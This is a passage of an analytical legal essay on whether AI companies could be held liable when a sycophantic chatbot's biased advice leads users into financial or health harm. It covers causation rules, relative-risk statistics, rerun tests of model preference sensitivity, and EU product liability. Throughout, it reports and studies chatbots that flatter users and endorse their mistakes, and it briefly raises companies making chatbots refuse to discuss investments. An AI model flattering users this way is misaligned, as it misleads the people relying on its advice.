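She could also argue that her uncertainty about the cause is the kind that the asbestos cases excuse. Even recordings of every conversation she had would not show which one was decisive. She may not know herself, since most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment noticed no difference between a chatbot that endorsed their mistakes and one that corrected them. And if a company can escape liability by pointing to everybody else who encouraged its users, its duty to give frank advice is worth very little.

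The company would compare her to the baby in *Wilsher*. She might have invested out of loyalty to her friend, because she hated her job, or because she wanted to use money she had just inherited. These reasons do not work in substantially the same way as a chatbot's praise. Any of them could have been enough, and the chatbot's bias is no evidence about which one led her to invest. Asbestos causes almost every mesothelioma, but 20,000 people in this example would make the same bad choice with an unbiased chatbot.

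The company could add that proof is not inherently impossible. Courts regularly decide whether a client would have signed a contract if his solicitor had advised him properly. They read the letters, listen to the client and ask what he did when other people warned him. A user who asked the chatbot three times whether to back out, and stayed in each time because of its answer, could prove her case the same way. If this investor has no such evidence, she is in the same position as the relatives in *Rehman*, and the company might be able to test what an unbiased model would have told her.

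An English court would probably agree with the company. Lord Rodger's condition about risk to the particular claimant is another obstacle, which asbestos workers do not face. Asbestos doesn't protect anyone from mesothelioma, but a chatbot's agreement sometimes saves a user from a bad decision, so a bias that raises the risk for users as a group may have lowered it for the woman in court. She would need some evidence about similar users asking similar questions.

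Her case would be closer to *Fairchild* if all the encouragement came from AI systems with a similar bias and it were clear that she would not have invested without it. Every possible cause would then be a wrong of the same kind. The court would still have to accept that financial losses qualify and that nobody could ever work out which system was responsible.

### If any nudge sufficed

If a court agreed with the investor that any measurable push toward a bad decision was enough, all 23,000 people who lost money could claim. The bias raised the risk for each of them, at least if it never helped anyone. Total damages would depend on whether the court followed *Barker* or section 3.

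| Rule | Each of the 23,000 receives | The company pays |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Nothing | Nothing |
| Increase in risk, divided as in *Barker* | About $1,300 | $30 million |
| Increase in risk, full liability as under section 3 | $10,000 | $230 million |

Under full liability, the company would pay almost eight times the losses its bias caused, mostly to people who would have lost their money anyway. The *Barker* rule produces the right total only if somebody has measured the increase in risk, and it still gives most of the money to people the bias didn't harm.

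Overpayment on that scale could itself cause harm. A company facing a $230 million bill might stop its chatbot from discussing investments, and people whom even a biased chatbot would have talked out of a bad investment would then lose their money. Removing the bias would be better, and full liability gives the company a strong reason to try. But if a jury can find bias in any encouraging phrase, the company may think it safer to refuse to answer than to answer frankly.

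There is still a case for the harsher rule of full liability, because few people sue over $10,000 and many would never suspect the chatbot. If only about one in eight of the 23,000 sued, full liability would make the company pay roughly what its bias had cost, while *Barker* would make it pay about an eighth of that. But nobody can know in advance how many will sue, and publicity could prompt enough claims to make the total ruinous.

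Master Davison objected to a similar result in *Rehman*. On the relatives' argument, a care worker who unknowingly had Covid and left off a mask for one day might be responsible for every later infection in the home. Similarly, a chatbot's developer might be liable for whatever a user did after a single sycophantic reply. The requirement that the increase in risk be "material" is supposed to prevent this, but English judges have declined to set a figure for what counts as material. Leaving that to the trial judge is tolerable for asbestos, where the exception covers one disease and a few closely related claims. It would be much less tolerable for advice, because there would be no limit on the kinds of decision that could end up in court.

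Climate litigation has raised the same worry. In *Smith v Fonterra*, Michael Smith is suing seven New Zealand companies over their greenhouse gas emissions. He wants the court to hold each contributor responsible even if the harm would have happened without that contributor's emissions. The companies reply that everyone contributes to climate change and suffers from it, so liability would have no end (Holt 2026, *Material contribution*). In 2024 New Zealand's Supreme Court allowed the claim to go to trial, but in May 2026 the government announced that it would change the law to block such liability. Parliament also intervened in the asbestos cases, to help victims after English judges limited what they could collect. If a court made AI companies pay whenever their advice nudged someone toward harm, a legislature might well intervene to protect the companies.

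## When can population statistics prove that one person was harmed?

In the asbestos cases, a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant probably caused her illness. Under another approach she does, but she can use statistics to prove it. If a hazard more than doubles the rate at which people fall ill, most of their illnesses would not have happened without it, and many courts will accept that it probably caused any given one. The bias in the savings example has a much smaller effect, but that is an average over 100,000 users, and the risk could have more than doubled for a smaller group of them.

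### From two rates to one probability

Relative risk is the rate of harm among people who were exposed divided by the rate among people who weren't. In the savings example, 23% of users chose badly with the biased chatbot and 20% would have done so with an unbiased one, so the relative risk is 23 ÷ 20, or 1.15.

Call the relative risk RR. For every case that would have occurred anyway, the exposed group has RR cases, of which RR − 1 are extra. The excess fraction, which is the share of bad outcomes among the exposed that exceeds the number expected without exposure, is therefore:

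(RR − 1) / RR

For the savings example this is 0.15 ÷ 1.15, the same 13% as before. At a relative risk of 2 it is exactly 50%. A claimant must show more than 50%, so she needs a relative risk above 2, at least if nothing distinguishes her from the other people who suffered the same harm.

In Batista and Griffiths's number game, 94.1% of players with the default chatbot failed to find the rule, compared with 70.5% of those who saw random examples. The relative risk of failure is about 1.33, and the excess fraction is about 25%. So although the default chatbot cut the success rate by four fifths, the chance that it caused a particular user's failure was only about one in four.

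No chatbot could have doubled the risk in that game, because 70.5% of players failed with random examples. Even a chatbot that made everybody fail would have a relative risk of only 1.42. Gentry describes the same problem in medical cases in *Damned Causation*. A patient who was already more likely to die than survive can never show that a doctor's mistake doubled her risk of death. The test therefore favours people who make unusual mistakes. A chatbot can't double the number of users who underestimate the cost of a new kitchen if most people already do, though it might double the number who stop taking insulin.

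### How courts came to ask for a doubling

In 1976 the US government vaccinated millions of people against swine flu, and some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes an early statement of the rule from one of the resulting lawsuits, *Cook v. United States* (1982). The court reasoned that once vaccination more than doubles the risk, there is a greater than 50% chance that the vaccine caused a given case. It compared people at the same interval after vaccination rather than relying on one average.

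Vietnam War veterans sued the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces had sprayed in Vietnam, blaming it for cancers and other illnesses. In 1984 the judge, Jack Weinstein, described two versions of the more-likely-than-not rule. Under the strong version, a claimant always needs some evidence about her own case as well as statistics. Under the weak version, statistics are enough if they put the probability of causation above 50%. Weinstein preferred the weak version for mass exposures, where evidence about individuals rarely exists. Requiring such evidence could let a company pay nothing even when it had almost certainly injured thousands of people.

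Weinstein thought even the weak version worked badly. If scientists expect 1,000 cancers in a population and find 1,100, each patient has about a 9% chance of being one of the extra hundred, so nobody recovers anything. If experts put the increase somewhere between 80% and 120%, either every patient wins or none does, depending on which estimate the judge prefers. He thought it better to work out the harm to the whole group. The main case settled, but he dismissed the claims of veterans who had stayed out of the settlement. He wrote in *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Lit* (1985) that many deserved help from the government but "cannot obtain aid through this suit against private corporations".

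Another federal judge, Bruce Jenkins, did not require a doubling of the risk. Nearly 1,200 people had sued the government over fallout from atomic bomb tests in Nevada, alleging some 500 deaths and injuries, according to Judge Logan in *Allen v. United States*. Jenkins tried 24 of the claims to find a framework for the rest. In 1984 he held that claimants had to show that the government had carelessly put an identifiable group, including them, at greater risk, and that persuasive factors connected their illnesses with radiation. The government then had to prove that the fallout was not the cause. Weinstein objected that this could make a defendant pay for far more harm than it had done, and that a defendant with such proof would not have needed a special rule. An appeal court reversed Jenkins's decision in 1987 because the government was immune from the claims, so it did not settle whether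 he was right about causation.

The doubling rule became best known through a lawsuit over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that about 17.5 million pregnant American women took. Two children born with malformed limbs sued its maker. Such defects occur in fewer than one birth in 1,000 without the drug, so Kozinski (1995), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, required evidence that they occurred in more than two per 1,000 births with it. None of the children's statistical experts would say they did. Kozinski added that a relative risk below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation".

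Two years later, the Texas Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Havner* (1997). Kelly Havner was born without fully formed fingers on her right hand, and a jury had awarded her family $3.75 million in compensation, plus punitive damages. The court left the family with nothing because none of the more than thirty published studies of Bendectin had concluded that it increased the risk of limb defects. As Mondaq's *Texas Supreme Court Imposes Strict Standards Governing Use of Epidemiological Evidence* explains, the judges required statistically significant studies showing a doubled risk, at a dose and duration like the claimant's. They also said that a relative risk of 2 was not a "litmus test", but the rule is still not easy to satisfy. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (Hecht, 2011), the court applied it to the painkiller Vioxx and threw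 out another jury's award.

In England, *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002) concerned women who had suffered cardiovascular injuries while taking a newer type of contraceptive pill. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory*, the injuries had several contributing causes, which made the but-for test hard to apply, so the court asked whether the pill had doubled the risk. The judge put the relative risk at about 1.7, and the women lost. That figure compared the newer pill with older contraceptive pills rather than with no pill, and the choice of baseline matters as much for chatbots. In the savings example, 26,000 people would have chosen badly with no adviser. Compared with that baseline, the biased chatbot has a relative risk of 0.88 and appears to reduce harm.

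English judges have not fully committed to the test. According to *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (Laleng and Feeny, 2021), the Supreme Court discussed it in *Sienkiewicz*, the case of the office worker with mesothelioma, but did not need it to decide the case.

### Just below the line and just above it

Kozinski admitted that his rule would produce unjust results. People injured by a drug get nothing if it less than doubles the risk, while a more generous rule pays many people the drug did not injure. The savings example shows how abruptly one injustice replaces the other. The table assumes that 20,000 of the 100,000 users would choose badly with an unbiased chatbot, that the bias never saves anyone from a bad choice, and that everyone who loses $10,000 sues.

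| Bad choices with the biased chatbot | Relative risk | Excess fraction | Loss the bias causes | What the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 1.15 | 13% | $30 million | Nothing |
| 38,000 | 1.9 | 47% | $180 million | Nothing |
| 42,000 | 2.1 | 52% | $220 million | $420 million |

The harm rises by about a fifth between the last two rows, but the bill goes from nothing to almost twice the harm.

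A fixed threshold also produces odd results in ordinary accidents. Gentry cites research in which each 1% increase in speed raises the chance of a crash by about 2%. If courts applied the doubling rule to speeding, they could not find that speeding caused a crash in a 70 mph zone unless the driver was going at least 105 mph. If a driver was going 90, juries instead look at the skid marks and ask whether he could have stopped in time.

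The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, accepts that a study showing a doubled risk can support a claim. But it considers requiring one usually inappropriate, because a claimant may be able to show that her own risk differed from the average. This seems better than always requiring a doubled risk. If a claimant has a study showing a relative risk of 1.8 and a credible record of what she was about to do, a jury should hear both.

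### What a study has to get right

A relative risk is reliable only if the comparison behind it is sound. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for US judges, suggests asking whether researchers measured exposure reliably, whether they had better information about one group than the other, and whether they defined the harm clearly. A survey of chatbot users could easily fail the second check, because people who lost money have more reason to search their conversations for flattery than people whose investments did well.

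Confounding occurs when something else explains both the exposure and the harm. People who enjoy taking risks may also seek a chatbot's approval for those risks more often, so heavy users could lose more money even if the advice had no effect. Randomly assigning people to chatbots removes this problem. Where an experiment isn't possible, English courts have used the Bradford Hill criteria, a list of considerations such as whether a causal link is plausible and coherent with other knowledge.

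Chance can also produce a difference between groups. In Weinstein's example, the number of cancers would typically vary by about 32, so 1,050 cases instead of 1,000 could easily be due to chance, but 1,100 probably would not be. With a 95% margin of error, the relative risk is between 1.13 and 1.17 in the savings example and between roughly 1.2 and 1.5 in the number game, which had far fewer players. More data would narrow these ranges, but both are already well below 2.

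The hardest requirement for a sycophancy claimant may be fit, which means the study has to concern people like her in circumstances like hers. Mengersen and colleagues note that even general causation has to hold at the claimant's level of exposure. Texas courts also require her to rule out other plausible causes with reasonable certainty. The 25% excess fraction comes from people guessing rules about numbers with GPT-5.1, so a court couldn't apply it to someone who asked a different model about her pension.

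Kozinski also gave great weight to whether experts had studied the subject before anyone hired them to testify, and none of the Bendectin experts had. Published experiments on sycophancy would do better on this point, because most researchers who study flattering chatbots don't do it for a lawsuit.

### When the excess fraction is too low

The excess fraction is the share of harmed people who would have escaped the harm without the exposure. Greenland and Robins (1988) showed in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* that this share can be far smaller than the share who were harmed by the exposure.

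They imagined soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of the soldiers develop leukaemia, when only 18 would have without the exposure. The excess fraction is 6 in 24, or 25%. Perhaps the radiation caused leukaemia in six men and did not affect the other 18. But it may instead have brought every case forward by five years, so that six men who would have fallen ill after the study ended fell ill during it. In that case, it harmed all 24, and each man's probability of causation is 100%. Both explanations produce the same totals, so a larger study couldn't distinguish them. Only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could show which is right.

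Bad advice can also change when a harm happens, or how severe it is, without changing whether it happens. Suppose a woman who planned to leave her job next spring leaves in October because a chatbot encouraged her, and loses six months' pay. A study that counted resignations at the end of the following year would not detect this harm, because she would have resigned by then anyway. Or suppose a man puts $10,000 into his friend's business instead of $4,000. If the business fails, researchers who count only whether people lost money will miss the extra $6,000 he lost.

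Defence lawyers have a partial answer to this. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) argues that researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for each period after exposure, which would reveal illnesses that came early. This helps if the exposure brings illness forward by a similar amount in most people, but it can't show what would have happened to a particular soldier without the exposure.

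Greenland and Robins's examples assume that the exposure never protects anyone. Sycophancy sometimes does, which is another reason the excess fraction can be too low. In the version of the savings example where the bias ruins 5,000 decisions and rescues 2,000, the excess fraction is still 13%, but the bias causes 22% of the bad outcomes.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, derive limits on the probability that an exposure caused a claimant's harm, assuming a well-run experiment and a claimant who resembles the people in it. The probability is at least the excess fraction. It is at most the share of unexposed people who avoid the harm divided by the share of exposed people who suffer it, or 100% if that ratio is greater than one.

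In the number game, these limits are close together. Out of every 100 players, about 94 failed with the default chatbot, and 29.5 would have succeeded with random examples. The chatbot can therefore have caused at most 29.5 of the 94 failures, and the probability that it caused any particular player's failure is between 25% and 31%. A player who sued would probably be wrong to blame the chatbot for their failure, however it affected people's reasoning.

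In the savings example, however, the limits are 13% and 100%. In principle, the bias could have caused all 23,000 bad decisions and prevented the 20,000 that would have happened without it. The totals alone can't rule this out, though nobody would believe it. Dawid and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that causation is improbable because the relative risk is below 2. Kozinski's remark that such a figure tends to disprove causation goes too far unless we have good reason to think that the exposure rarely helps anyone and doesn't merely hasten harm that would have happened anyway.

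This rarely helps a claimant, because she has to prove a probability of more than 50%, and a range of 13% to 100% doesn't do that. But it does mean that a company shouldn't be able to end a case just by showing a relative risk of 1.15 if the claimant has evidence of her own.

### Can a number prove anything about one person?

Even a relative risk of 3 leaves some philosophers and judges uneasy. L. Jonathan Cohen explained why in 1977 with the paradox of the gatecrasher. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The other 501 climbed the fence, and the organiser issued no tickets. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price of admission. There is a 50.1% chance that the spectator climbed the fence, so he should lose under the weak version of the rule. The organiser could sue the other 999 on the same evidence and win every time, although 499 of the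 thousand had paid.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the organiser's evidence lacks the right causal connection to what the man did. If a guard truthfully testifies that he saw the man on the fence, the man's climbing explains the testimony. But whether this man paid doesn't explain why hundreds of other people climbed the fence. If the court correctly finds against him, it is right only by luck, and Thomson thought a defendant is entitled to a verdict that doesn't depend on luck.

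The excess fraction has the same weakness, because a study of a dangerous drug would produce virtually the same figure whether the drug caused a particular patient's illness or she would have gotten it anyway.

One reply, which Weinstein took from the law professor David Rosenberg, is that evidence about individuals is also a matter of probability. The guard may have poor eyesight or a grudge. If guards in his position identify the right person six times in ten, it is hard to see why a court should trust him over a good study with an excess fraction of 67%. Thomson could answer that her point was about whether the evidence depends on what the man did, as the guard's testimony does, and not about accuracy. But a claimant who loses to the less accurate kind of evidence would take little comfort from that.

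The rodeo organiser could have issued tickets, but most patients in a mass exposure could not have collected better evidence about their own cells, so there is less reason to hold the missing evidence against them. A wrong verdict in the rodeo case also punishes someone who did nothing wrong, whereas a drug company that loses has at least been careless and has injured most of the people suing it. This is probably the best argument for accepting statistics alone as proof when the exposure has more than doubled the risk.

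Population statistics are weaker proof of individual harm when the cause is advice. Oxford Law Blogs reports a common objection among evidence scholars that treating someone as an average member of a group denies their ability to act differently from it. The objection applies to an investor but not to a tumour, because she had her own reasons for investing and a court can ask her about them. If she had ignored the chatbot's praise for two other schemes that month, her own record would be better evidence than the average. Judges would therefore probably expect her testimony and her chatbot conversations even if a study showed a doubled risk, and she would want to offer them anyway.

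### Which users might have a doubled risk?

Claimants can sometimes pass the threshold by comparing themselves with a narrower group. Kozinski gave the example of a study in which smoking multiplies the risk of a birth defect by 1.5 and drinking by 1.8. A smoker who doesn't drink could use a comparison of smokers and non-smokers that excludes drinkers. Defects due to drinking would no longer inflate the background rate, so the relative risk of smoking for her group might exceed 2. Gentry similarly wants courts to start by finding the figure that fits the claimant.

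Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 users in the savings example had no other adviser and kept pressing the chatbot after it raised doubts. Of these, 1,000 would choose badly with an unbiased chatbot, and 2,500 do with the biased one. Their relative risk is 2.5 and their excess fraction is 60%. Among the other 95,000 users, bad choices rise only from 19,000 to 20,500, and the excess fraction is 7%. The totals are still 20,000 and 23,000. The 2,500 people in the smaller group who chose badly now have a case, but the bias also harmed 1,500 people outside that group, whose claims are even weaker than before.

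Users who keep pressing are a reasonable group in which to look for a doubled risk. In Naveed and Fain's tests, when a user insisted on a wrong answer, the objective version of the model was wrong 18% of the time and the unmodified one 40%. That is a relative risk of 2.2, though for wrong answers rather than bad decisions. Their experiments with people found no comparable effect, but those people were discussing policy or writing emails. Someone demanding reassurance that she can safely stop her medication might be much more likely to act on the answer. The rate of a serious mistake also has more room to double when few people make it unprompted.

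To measure how much sycophancy raises the risk of harm among users who push back, a company could give every user the same first reply and wait until someone rejects it and asks again. It would then randomly assign half of those users to its ordinary model and half to the least sycophantic version it could reasonably offer, and follow both groups until it knew how their decisions had turned out. If the models differed from the start, the sycophantic one would agree sooner, its users would have less need to press, and the people who pressed each model would no longer be alike. Researchers should also name the subgroup before seeing the results, because a search through enough subgroups will turn up one whose risk appears to have doubled.

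The experiment needs fewer people if the mistake is common. If bad choices rise from 20% to 50%, a relative risk of 2.5, about 800 people in each group would give an 80% chance that the whole margin of error for the relative risk lies above 2. If they rise from 2% to 5%, the relative risk is the same, but each group would need about 11,000 people.

Another way to learn more, which Dawid and colleagues describe, is to combine an experiment with records of what people pick for themselves. Suppose a company lets 100,000 users pick a frank or a friendly chatbot, and half pick each. Of those who pick the frank one, 18,000 choose badly, compared with 7,000 of those who pick the friendly one. Suppose also that an experiment shows that 20,000 of the 100,000 would choose badly if everyone had the frank chatbot. The people who picked it already account for 18,000 of those, which leaves only 2,000 among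 the people who picked the friendly one. So at least 5,000 of the 7,000 friendly users who chose badly would have chosen well with the frank chatbot. Each of the 7,000 could therefore show a probability of at least 71% that they would have chosen well with the frank chatbot, even though the company's records alone make the friendly one look much safer.

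## Can rerunning the model show what it did to one user?

If the company has kept a user's conversation and the version of the model that produced it, an expert may be able to enter the same messages again, change one detail and see how the reply changes. Nobody can do a similar test on a cancer patient to see whether she would have stayed healthy without the asbestos. The test gives evidence about the advice one user received, which a study of 100,000 people can't provide. But it shows only what the model would have told the user, and she still has to prove what she would have done.

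### How the test works

Stanford Law School's article describes a test for "preference sensitivity", which is how much an answer depends on what the user wants to hear. The tester gives the model the same facts twice, each time with the same neutral request to assess the letter in which Dela Torre's lawyer refused to reopen her settlement. In one version the user hints that she hopes the letter is wrong, and in the other she gives no hint. The tester then compares the conclusions, the confidence in them, the legal authorities cited, the treatment of law that goes against the user, and the action recommended.

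Next, the tester changes a fact that should matter, such as whether Dela Torre ever signed the release. The answer should now change, and a refusal counts as an answer. This step catches a model that passed the first step by telling everyone the same thing. The tester repeats these steps many times and over whole conversations, because a model can pass on a single question and still drift towards agreement as the conversation gets longer.

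The test works best when the user's wishes are irrelevant to the right answer. For example, whether a release is binding doesn't depend on what anyone hopes. But if a woman asks whether to leave her job, a good careers adviser would take into account how much she wants to leave, so a tester would have to ask something narrower, such as whether her savings would last a year.

### Eighty endorsements against fifty

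Suppose the investor in the savings example saved her conversation, in which she plainly hoped for approval. An expert reruns it 100 times as she wrote it and 100 times without the hopeful phrases. The expert then repeats both sets of runs with her friend's healthy accounts replaced by ones that show three years of losses.

| Accounts given to the model | Endorsements in 100 runs, neutral user | Endorsements in 100 runs, hopeful user |
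|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 50 | 80 |
| Three years of losses | 10 | 60 |

The first row shows that the model's advice depended on what she wanted. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, and the 95% confidence interval is about 17 to 43 points. Running each version 1,000 times would narrow it to roughly 26 to 34, without anyone having to wait to see whether a business failed. The second row shows that her hopes also made the model less responsive to bad news, since the losses reduced endorsements by 40 with a neutral user but by only 20 with a hopeful one.

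The test doesn't show that 50 endorsements is the right number. If the business was a sound investment on the information available, a frank adviser would have endorsed it every time, and the hopeful user got the better advice.

Even if the endorsement was wrong, the chance that her hopeful phrases produced it is only 30 in 80, or 37.5%, because about 50 of the 80 endorsements would have happened without them. This is the excess fraction again, calculated for replies instead of people. She would therefore fall short of 50% even if the court was certain that she would have kept her money if the chatbot had discouraged her. To exceed 50%, she would need the neutral version to endorse the plan in fewer than 40 runs.

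Her case would be much stronger if the real accounts had shown losses. The chance would then be 50 in 60, or 83%, because the model would rarely have endorsed such a plan for a neutral user. Reruns are therefore most useful when the advice was plainly bad.

Repeated advice can also help her case. Suppose she asked the chatbot about the healthy accounts on four separate occasions, it endorsed the plan each time, and a single discouraging reply would have stopped her. If each reply is independent of the others, the biased model would endorse the plan all four times about 41% of the time, and the neutral version only about 6%. The chance that bias made the difference is then about 85%. In one long conversation, a model's later replies tend to agree with its earlier ones, so the true figure would probably be lower.

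### From the advice to the decision

Experts can't rerun the user's decision, so they have to estimate the endorsement's effect on it from research on similar people. Suppose that research shows that 60% invest after an endorsement and 40% after a doubtful reply. For someone who invested after an endorsement, the chance that it made the difference is 20 in 60, or a third. If the chance that the bias caused the endorsement is 37.5%, and the two links are independent, the chance that the bias caused her loss is a third of 37.5%, or 12.5%. This is almost the same as the estimate from population statistics.

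Her lawyer could ask a second AI model to play her part and see whether it invests, but that would be evidence about the second model rather than about her. Her own testimony is better, although knowing that the business failed may bias it. The best evidence is probably what she wrote at the time, such as a refusal to her friend that she drafted just before consulting the chatbot and never sent.

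The user must prove both that the bias produced the reply and that the reply changed her decision. If each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance of both is only 49%. A court might not multiply the probabilities, however. Judges treat a fact as certain once it is more likely than not, so a judge who considered each point separately could find for her even though the combined probability is just under 50%.

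### What a rerun can miss

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get different replies, and one rerun proves very little. Randomness also makes the 37.5% figure less certain than it looks. That figure assumes that whenever the model would have endorsed the plan for a neutral user, it would also have endorsed it for a hopeful one. If we instead treat the neutral reply as an independent random draw, there is a 50% chance that it would not have endorsed the plan. But a new draw from the biased model would also have failed to endorse it 20% of the time, so part of that 50% reflects chance rather than bias. The limits that Dawid and colleagues derived put the probability between 37.5% and 62.5%, and no number of further runs would narrow that range.

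Long conversations are harder to rerun than single questions. The investor wrote her tenth message in response to the chatbot's ninth reply. If the expert changes an earlier reply, the investor's later messages may no longer make sense, and somebody has to guess what she would have written instead. If the expert leaves the earlier replies alone, any flattery in them can still influence the chatbot's tenth reply.

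The result also depends on which model the biased one is compared with. The Stanford test keeps the same model and changes the user, but a court would usually want to know what a properly designed model would have told the same user. Several such models might be equally good on average and still disagree about her case, which machine-learning researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose three acceptable models, given her actual messages, would endorse her plan in 30, 50 and 70 runs out of 100. The chance that the defect produced her endorsement would then be 62.5%, 37.5% or 12.5%. She would choose the first model for comparison, and the company would choose the third. Averaging the three seems fairest if the company could reasonably have offered any of them, but the average is 37.5%, which is too low for her to win.

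The expert also needs the model the user had. Companies retire models, and even the same model behaves differently with new instructions or different search results. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) advises companies to record the model version, prompts, connected tools, information sources and safety settings, so that it is clear what the product was at a given time. If the company no longer has the old version, tests of its successor are weak evidence either way, because the company may have since reduced the flattery.

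Some chatbots also store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. If the investor had spent months telling hers how much she hated her job, it could still draw on that when answering the neutral version of her question. An expert using a new account might find no bias, so the rerun needs a copy of the chatbot's memory as it was that evening.

Full cooperation from the company may not be enough to prove a victim's case. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) used cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools to examine the difficulties an expert would face even after the defendant handed over its documentation, training data and logs. They concluded that the law should ease the burden of proof on victims. Sycophancy is simpler in one respect, since a tester can show that a model flatters its users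 without knowing why it does.

### Who has to produce the evidence

The user may have the conversation, but the company has nearly all the other evidence. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other through discovery. According to K&L Gates, records of testing, monitoring and changes to a product remain central to discovery. For someone suing over sycophantic advice, the most valuable document might be a test that the company ran before release. A judge can also order a company to keep records it would normally delete. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep such chat logs in a copyright case brought by The New York Times.

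If a company has lost the records, Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what the court can do. The rule applies only if the company was in a lawsuit or expected one and so should have kept the records, didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and can't replace them. The judge may then order what is needed to make up for the disadvantage to the claimant. But the judge can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the claimant of them. Routine deletion after 30 days, before anyone had complained, would usually have no consequences under the rule.

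A jury could infer from a missing log that the chatbot endorsed the plan, or from a missing test that the company knew about the bias. It would be much harder to infer from either that the investor would have kept her money if the chatbot hadn't endorsed the plan.

### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Product Liability Directive* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) makes both kinds of evidence easier to obtain or do without. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless an update substantially modifies them, which makes them new products. Companies and claimants will probably argue about whether giving an existing chatbot a new model counts as a substantial modification.

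Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The company can't exclude its liability in its terms of service, though a court can reduce her damages if she was partly at fault.

The Directive covers AI systems that people use over the internet, but information is not a product, according to the recitals, which explain the Directive's aims. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper column was not a defective product, although it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that the same reasoning applies to its chatbot's advice. The claimant could reply that the defect is in the software,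 which gives different advice to people with the same facts. The preference-sensitivity test would be good evidence for that reply.

Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the court must require the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can take steps to protect trade secrets. The recitals add that a company may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying existing evidence. It is less clear that a court could make a company rerun its model, because that would produce evidence that did not exist before. The claimant can also be required to disclose evidence, so the company could ask for her other conversations and her messages to friends.

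If the company fails to disclose evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product lacks a legally required means of logging. This second route may not help many chatbot users, because the logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and an ordinary chatbot is usually not one. Those duties also generally won't start before December 2027, after the delay described in Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026).

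The presumptions about causation could matter more. If a claimant proves the defect, and her damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it. Suppose a man in Budapest wants to stop taking his blood pressure tablets, a chatbot agrees with him because he wants to stop, and he has a stroke. If he proves the defect, and the court accepts that strokes are typical of it, the presumption covers every causal step from the defect to the stroke, including his decision to stop the tablets. The company would then have to show that he would have stopped anyway, which is the question that rerunning the model leaves open.

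A second presumption helps claimants who face "excessive difficulties", in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. They need only show that the defect is a likely cause. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. It is uncertain how much this would help with sycophancy, where the main difficulty is often explaining the user's own mind. It is also unclear how probable a "likely" cause must be. The European Union contrasts it with national standards that often demand a high degree of probability, so it might mean no more than the balance of probabilities that English and American claimants already have to meet.

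The company can rebut either presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although that would be hard to argue for a bias that shows up in a few hundred runs. Under the Directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant could not prove a defect only by pointing to a rival's franker chatbot.

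But the Directive offers nothing to most people who receive biased advice, because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the investor could not claim her $10,000, although the man in Budapest could claim the wages he lost because of his stroke. Nippon could not claim either, because only natural persons can.

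### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive generally binds private companies only through national laws, which all 27 member states must pass by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had passed theirs: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). As of 4 December, Austria's parliament still had no government bill to consider, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

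National laws may also differ. The Directive mostly forbids countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules, but Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had drafted a less demanding version of the "excessive difficulties" condition. Courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

These rules do not apply in the United Kingdom, where product liability law dates from 1987. According to Clyde & Co, that law might cover an AI-enabled fridge but is unlikely to cover a standalone AI system. A British user who had a stroke would therefore probably have to sue in negligence, without the Directive's presumptions.

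People in the EU with purely financial losses also have to rely on other national laws. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law. In October, the European Parliament was split over whether to revive the proposal, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

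## Should companies pay in proportion to the probability of causation?

An investor who reruns the chatbot, or finds a study of people like her, might show a 40% probability that its bias caused her loss, up from 13%. Under the ordinary rule she would still get nothing. Proportional liability would pay her 40% of her damages. Many American courts do something similar for patients whose doctors reduced their chance of recovery. English courts have refused to do this for patients, though they compensate clients who lost opportunities because of a solicitor's bad advice. Proportional liability would charge the company behind a slightly biased chatbot about what the bias costs, but most of the money would go to people the bias did not harm.

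### Errors that don't cancel out

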